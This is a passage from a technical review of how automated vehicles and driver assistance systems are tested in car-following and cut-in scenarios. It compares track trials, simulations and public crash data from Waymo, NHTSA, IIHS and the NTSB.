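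In the easier cut-ins, the car responded fairly reliably and mostly avoided a collision with braking below 5 m/s². In the harder ones, it often failed to brake and the driver had to step in. Leggett and Calcroft attribute this mainly to detection, because such systems often recognize a vehicle by its front or rear, whereas a car changing lanes shows its side.

The target may have caused some of the failures. The soft car's front and rear were certified to resemble a small car on radar, but its side was not. If the side reflects radar differently from a real car's, the test may be harder or easier than a real cut-in. The platform also had trouble moving sideways faster than 1.5 m/s, so the trial provides little evidence about sharp swerves, where the UN reference models differ most from human drivers.

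The proposed rating would reward manufacturers for systems that work in many conditions, but only if tests support the manufacturer's claims. A system that covers 70% of the listed conditions could score at most 70%. This limit would discourage a manufacturer from excluding rain just to avoid a test in the rain.

### Comparing production cars

*Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of emergency braking at a German proving ground. The insurer Swiss Re ran the tests over eight months in 2023 with twelve production cars and a prototype that used only lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car-to-car tests included stationary and slower vehicles ahead, but no braking lead vehicle or cut-ins.

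The ego vehicle's approach speed increased in steps of 10 km/h, from 55 km/h up to 125 km/h. The team stopped when the system no longer reacted at all and counted every higher speed as a failure. The range extends well above the 80 km/h maximum in Euro NCAP's emergency braking tests of the time. Testing at these higher speeds is useful because US crashes with a slower lead vehicle are unusually deadly, probably because of speed.

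Weighted by how common each type of crash is in the European Union, the results implied that the prototype would prevent 13% more car-to-car collisions than the best production car. The production cars differed much more from one another. The best would prevent about 17 times as many collisions as either of two others, and another would prevent none.

These figures are better for spotting large differences than for ranking similar cars. Di Lillo and colleagues made only one valid run per setting, so they could not test whether a difference was statistically significant. The safety driver intervened in about 43% of tests, and in those tests the team estimated the impact speed from the car's motion beforehand. That estimate leaves out any braking that would have started after the driver swerved.

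There are also reasons to be cautious about the prototype's lead. Developers tune production systems to avoid braking for no reason, but the prototype may not have been tuned this way, and the tests did not measure false alarms. The lidar company Luminar funded the study, although the paper states that the company had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

Cars with similar overall ratings can differ in how well they handle cut-ins. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives 2 of its 40 points to cut-ins and cut-outs by a car and 1 to those by a motorcyclist, so a test car could fail all of them and still score 37.

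### What a simulation has to include

A simulation can run thousands of cut-ins overnight, including ones too fast or violent for a soft target. Its results are only as accurate as its models of the sensors, the software, the brakes, the tyres and the other drivers.

The British trial shows how each part can go wrong. A supplier that had built the Toyota's radar, camera and brake systems combined its own models of them into a virtual car. At first, the brake model overstated how hard the car was braking, so the software eased off too soon and then braked again. The team corrected this error, but the virtual radar detected the target under ideal conditions, and the simulation left out weather, slight slopes and differences in road grip.

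Small errors in simulated braking can change a test's result. In the simulated cut-outs, the virtual car braked at up to about 11 m/s², more than the real car did and more than a friction coefficient of 1.0 allows. At a steady 11 m/s², a car stops from 60 km/h in 12.6 m. If it brakes at 9 m/s² over the same distance, it hits the stationary car at 26 km/h.

### Measuring agreement with the track

The simplest check is to compare pass/fail results from the simulation and the track, but a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If a car fails 5 of 50 track runs and passes all 50 in simulation, the results agree 90% of the time even though the simulation reproduced none of the failures. Testers should therefore count the track failures missing from the simulation separately from the simulated failures that don't occur on the track. They should then compare when braking starts, how hard it becomes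 and how small the gap gets.

Testers need a fixed rule for when braking starts, because sensor noise and lifting off the accelerator can look like light braking. For cruise control, Euro NCAP finds the first moment when deceleration exceeds 1.5 m/s², then works back to when it first rose above 0.2 m/s² and stayed above it for at least 0.3 s. Using the same rule for track and simulated runs keeps differences in method from being mistaken for differences in vehicle behaviour.

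In the British trial, the track and simulation results matched well for cut-outs. The car avoided a collision in both, although the virtual car stopped in a shorter distance. For cut-ins, the results matched only in the easier cases. In the harder ones, the virtual car generally avoided a collision by braking gently, while the real car sometimes did not respond. Leggett and Calcroft consider the trial a successful proof of concept, but the cut-in simulation overstated the car's safety by passing cases that the real car failed.

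The simulation also gave exactly the same result every time it ran a case, so it could not reproduce the real car's inconsistency. To do that, it would need random variation in what the sensors detect, set to match the variation seen in repeated track runs.

Manufacturers have the best models of their own cars but also an interest in the result, so testers usually let them supply the results and then check a sample. In its 2024 tests with a stationary or slower target, Euro NCAP asked manufacturers to predict the outcome at every speed, then tested ten randomly chosen cases with cars and ten with motorcyclists. If, for example, a car earned 6 points in the checked cases where the manufacturer had predicted 8, the laboratory multiplied the predicted score by 0.75.

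This discourages exaggeration, but if 5% of the predictions are wrong, ten random checks have a 60% chance of finding no error. The scheme also did not cover cut-ins, where the British trial found the worst disagreement.

United Nations guidance and the EU regulation on automated vehicles both limit the use of simulation in type approval, according to Tóth (2025) in *Methodology of highly automated and autonomous road vehicle testing*. Official tests can take several weeks, and a failure means more development and another round of testing. Simulation is therefore useful before approval for finding faults early, even where its results cannot replace a track test.

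### Scripted and reactive traffic

In many simulations, the other vehicles follow a fixed script, often a recording of real traffic, regardless of what the ego vehicle does. This makes runs easy to repeat and compare, but it can make a scenario appear more or less dangerous than it would be in real traffic.

Scripted traffic overstates danger when a real driver would have responded. For example, an ego vehicle slows from 110 to 80 km/h at 4 m/s² for a cut-in, with another car one second behind it. A car scripted to hold 110 km/h hits the ego vehicle after 4.7 s. A driver who slows the same way 1.5 s later loses 12.5 m of the 30.6 m gap and stays 18 m behind.

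A scripted test understates danger when the ego vehicle's behaviour would have encouraged another driver to make a riskier move. In a recording, a driver might abandon a lane change because the human driver behind closed the gap. If an automated vehicle that keeps a longer gap replaces the human driver behind, the scripted car still abandons the lane change, though on a real road it might well have cut in.

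Scripted tests also cannot show how early braking affects the traffic behind. *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues) uses simulated mixed traffic to compare vehicles that respond at the start of a cut-in with vehicles that wait until the other car crosses the lane boundary. In Euro NCAP's faster cut-in, a vehicle that responds at the start would brake about 1 s sooner, with about 15 m more room. Whether this makes the road safer depends partly on how the drivers behind respond.

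The result of a test with reactive traffic depends on the driver model. If every simulated driver behind is alert and brakes perfectly, an automated vehicle that brakes sharply for no reason appears safe. The model therefore needs data on how people respond in critical moments, which ordinary traffic recordings rarely contain. Researchers are collecting some of this data on test tracks. In a campaign in Spain, Punzo and Albano staged critical cut-ins to measure the timing, spacing and responses of human drivers, according to Digital Mobility Lab's *A critical cut-in unfolds on the CTAG test track* (2025).

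Scripted traffic works well for comparing two vehicles or two software versions, because the surrounding vehicles move the same way in each test. Estimating a crash rate requires traffic that reacts to the test vehicle, because the gaps and speeds it meets depend partly on how it drives. When a simulated collision depends on another driver doing nothing to avoid it, testers should rerun the case with a reactive driver before counting the collision against the test vehicle.

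## How the tests compare with automated vehicles' crashes on the road

On US city streets, automated vehicles rarely run into the vehicle ahead, which is encouraging for car-following, although other drivers often hit them. The crash reports contain little about cut-ins. No crash rate has been published for driverless cars on motorways, where the two scenarios matter most, and cars with driver assistance systems have hit stationary vehicles there at full speed.

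Most of the evidence comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reviewed 1,493 reported crashes of automated driving systems up to June 2025, of which only four involved a Level 3 prototype. The data therefore mainly describe city robotaxis and provide almost no evidence about the Level 3 motorway systems for which UN Regulation No. 157 was first written.

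### Striking and struck vehicles

Car-following tests check whether the automated vehicle hits the vehicle ahead, but not whether the vehicle behind hits it, which was the typical crash in early trials. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2017 study of California's crash reports, which found that in most of the crashes another vehicle rear-ended the automated one, usually when the automated vehicle was stopped or nearly stopped.

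That pattern still holds. In Wiacek's 446 rear-end crashes, the other vehicle did the hitting 97% of the time.

| Who was driving | Automated vehicle struck from behind | Automated vehicle hit the one ahead |
|---|---|---|
| System, no safety driver | 256 | 6 |
| System, with a safety driver | 156 | 0 |
| Safety driver, after deliberately taking over | 15 | 6 |

The zero in the second row is limited evidence of the system's safety, because safety drivers take over when they expect a collision. The six strikes in the last row may include some that the system would have caused and some that it would have avoided.

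Many of these crashes were very minor. Jang counted only crashes involving driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 that caused at least a visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. In rear-end crashes of that severity, automated vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the ratio is 1. Without the dominant operator, the automated vehicles' ratio was 0.14, with a much wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

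A ratio cannot show whether a vehicle strikes others less often or other vehicles strike it more often. Telling these apart requires mileage data, which only Waymo publishes in enough detail. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. It excluded motorways and crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police.

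| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The first two rows cover crashes between two vehicles. Even at the upper end of the interval, Waymo's vehicles hit the vehicle ahead 63% less often than human drivers did. They were struck 40% less often, but this result is less certain because its interval just includes no difference.

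### Waymo's injury crashes by type

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its benchmark is the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding motorways. The table covers crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault. The confidence intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, assuming the benchmark is exact.

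| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% (−58% to −36%) |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% (−91% to −69%) |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% (−98% to −94%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% (−100% to −90%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% (−97% to −84%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% (−94% to −74%) |
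| All types, including others | 1,023 | 182 | −82% (−85% to −79%) |

Rear-end crashes fell the least of the types in the table. They make up about 17% of the benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This would look like a weakness in car-following if crashes in which the Waymo vehicle hit the vehicle ahead were not separated from those in which it was hit from behind.

Waymo's table does not show which vehicle struck the other, but Jang's ratio can be used to estimate it. If that ratio applies here, Waymo's vehicles struck another vehicle in about 10 of the 88 crashes and were struck in about 78. Human drivers would have had about 85 crashes of each kind. On that estimate, Waymo has eliminated nearly 90% of the rear-end injury crashes that the tests address, in which its vehicle strikes another, but hardly any of those in which its vehicle is struck. The split is approximate because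 some of the crashes involve more than two vehicles and Jang's data include other companies.

### Does the automated vehicle's braking contribute?

If automated vehicles often braked without good reason, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit human-driven vehicles. Neither Teoh and colleagues' rates nor the estimate from Waymo's newer data shows that they do.

The movements before the crash also show little sign of a braking problem. In Wiacek's cases where another vehicle ran into a driverless one, the driverless vehicle was stationary in 78%, moving slowly at a steady speed in 13% and slowing down in 9%. A federal crash report from September 2026, reproduced by The Machine Record, describes a typical case. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when another car moved into its turning lane and hit it from behind, and a passenger reported a moderate injury.

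Jang compared the more serious rear-end crashes in which automated vehicles were hit with those in which human-driven vehicles were hit. The automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of their crashes and the human-driven vehicles in 65% of theirs, so automated vehicles are not being hit simply because they stand still more than other cars.

But a car reported as "stationary" may have braked hard just before the crash. Suppose an automated car brakes from 48 km/h at 6 m/s² and stops after 2.2 s. A driver following 1.2 s behind starts braking equally hard 1.5 s after the automated car does, and hits it at 25 km/h about a third of a second after it has stopped. A report could correctly describe the automated car as stationary, although its braking set off the crash. Investigators would need both vehicles' speeds in the seconds before impact to identify such cases.

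Braking by automated vehicles has contributed to at least some crashes. In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of its test vehicles, which had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled its software in 2025. Unnecessary braking is a real fault, but the data do not suggest that it explains most crashes in which automated vehicles are struck.

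### Cut-ins

As with human drivers' crashes, the collision type does not show whether a crash began with a cut-in. In the sideswipes involving driverless vehicles that Wiacek studied, the automated vehicle was stopped, parked or picking up a passenger in about three-quarters of cases, and going straight in only 18%. That leaves roughly 40 crashes over four years that could have begun with another vehicle cutting in on a moving automated vehicle.

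Other cut-in crashes would appear among the rear-end strikes, and Teoh and colleagues found two in 50 million miles. If Waymo's cars met cut-ins as often as the Safety Pilot cars in Michigan, about once every 5 miles, they met about 10 million cut-ins. Even if cut-ins caused both strikes, the rate would be 0.2 crashes per million cut-ins, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.7. The estimate excludes sideswipes and minor contacts, and cut-ins may be more or less common on Waymo's streets than in the Michigan driving.

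*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. The only collision in which the Waymo vehicle ran into the back of another vehicle was simulated. In that case, another driver cut in and immediately braked, apparently on purpose. The fixed cut-in rule in Regulation No. 157 does not cover a cut-in followed by immediate braking.

### Stationary and slow vehicles ahead

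Automated driving systems have occasionally failed to avoid a slow vehicle ahead. In February 2024, Waymo recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes. The truck was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes, and the software mispredicted its movement. A year earlier, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco after mispredicting how the bus would move.

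In both situations, the software failed because the vehicle ahead had an unusual shape or moved in an unusual way, not because the gap or closing speed was difficult. A track test with a soft target shaped like an ordinary car would probably not have revealed either fault, however many gaps and speeds it covered.

The deadliest failures in the tested situations involve driver assistance systems. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in early 2024, both using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives these details:

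| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the Ford | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| What it hit | A stationary car in its lane | Two stationary cars in its lane |
| Time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Braking or steering before impact | None recorded | None recorded |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments earlier, so the cases closely resembled cut-out scenarios. Neither the Ford drivers nor their systems reacted to the stationary vehicles.

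The NTSB concluded that a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness together were probably beyond the Ford's collision avoidance systems. It also blamed the San Antonio driver, who was looking at the car's display, and the Philadelphia driver, who was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. The speeding alone made a large difference, because a car braking at a steady 5 m/s² needs 105 m to stop from 72.4 mph but only 40 m from 45 mph.

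The car's driver monitoring could have detected the inattention but did not. A brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, and the camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Tests of a Level 2 system therefore have to cover driver monitoring as well as braking.

These two crashes fit a wider pattern. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, also a Level 2 system. Of the 467 crashes it analysed in detail, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. These counts show that collisions with vehicles ahead remain a leading type of failure when people rely on driver assistance. Whether such cars crash more often than others cannot be determined without mileage for comparable driving.

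### Driverless cars on motorways

Driverless motorway service has produced little evidence. Teoh and colleagues' study period ended before Waymo's driverless cars used motorways, and Waymo still leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles there. So neither source shows how driverless cars handle cut-ins or sudden braking at 100 km/h.

Regulators have acted on a different kind of problem. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online incident registry. Three of Waymo's cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Days later Waymo filed two software recalls, one for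 how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and the other for how they handled junctions where a person directs traffic. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

The incident with the patrol car shows a limit of car-following tests. To slow the traffic behind, an officer drives slowly and often weaves across several lanes. In terms of gap and speed, the patrol car is an ordinary slower lead vehicle. An automated car should stay behind it, but a test that checks only for contact would also pass one that changed lanes and overtook it without a collision.

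### Serious cases outside both scenarios

Many of the cases that have drawn the most attention involve neither car-following nor a cut-in. All of these concern automated driving systems:

- **Pedestrians:** An Uber test vehicle with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes. More recently, the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.
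- **School buses:** NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The cars had passed stopped school buses with their warning lights flashing. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed a software fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.
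- **Junctions:** On 16 November 2026, an oncoming vehicle travelling at speed hit a Waymo car that was standing at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

The stationary car in the Phoenix crash probably could not have prevented it, and no test of its braking would have changed the outcome. In the school-bus cases, by contrast, the cars could easily have stopped, but the software did not apply the rule correctly. A car could do well in following and cut-in tests and still be involved in either kind of incident.

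### How far the data can be trusted

Severe crashes are still rare in the data. Waymo's comparison implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 for human drivers. The difference is far too large to be chance, but three crashes are too few to compare by type. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so even a rate half as high would be hard to distinguish from the human one.

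Empty cars also lower the injury count. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang estimates that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes injury. Waymo points out that crashes with an airbag deployment, which do not depend on occupancy, fell by the same 82%. Rear-end crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 41%, from 57 to 34.

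Crash reporting is uneven. The same crash can appear more than once, and Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have confused automated driving with Level 2 assistance in their reports. It raised the damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so raw counts from before and after the change are not comparable. The NTSB considers the federal data on Level 2 systems probably incomplete, because manufacturers learn of crashes in different ways and sometimes late. Operators do not have to report their mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so nobody can calculate comparable rates for most of Waymo's competitors.

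The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and determine which vehicle struck the other. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded damage suggested that the automated vehicle was the striking one, the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore based the striking ratio on the recorded contact areas. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions, so their count of two strikes could be slightly too low, although at least two people had to agree on each case.

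The choice of benchmark matters most for rear-end crashes, because they show the smallest reduction relative to human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' human rate is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive and adds 47% for unreported crashes. Without that addition, the rear-end benchmark would fall from 169 crashes to 115, and Waymo's 88 would be 23% below it instead of 48%.

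The results may not apply to other roads. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. At such speeds a car can stop within a few metres, so a low rate of hitting the vehicle ahead is weak evidence that Waymo's cars follow other vehicles safely at 110 km/h.
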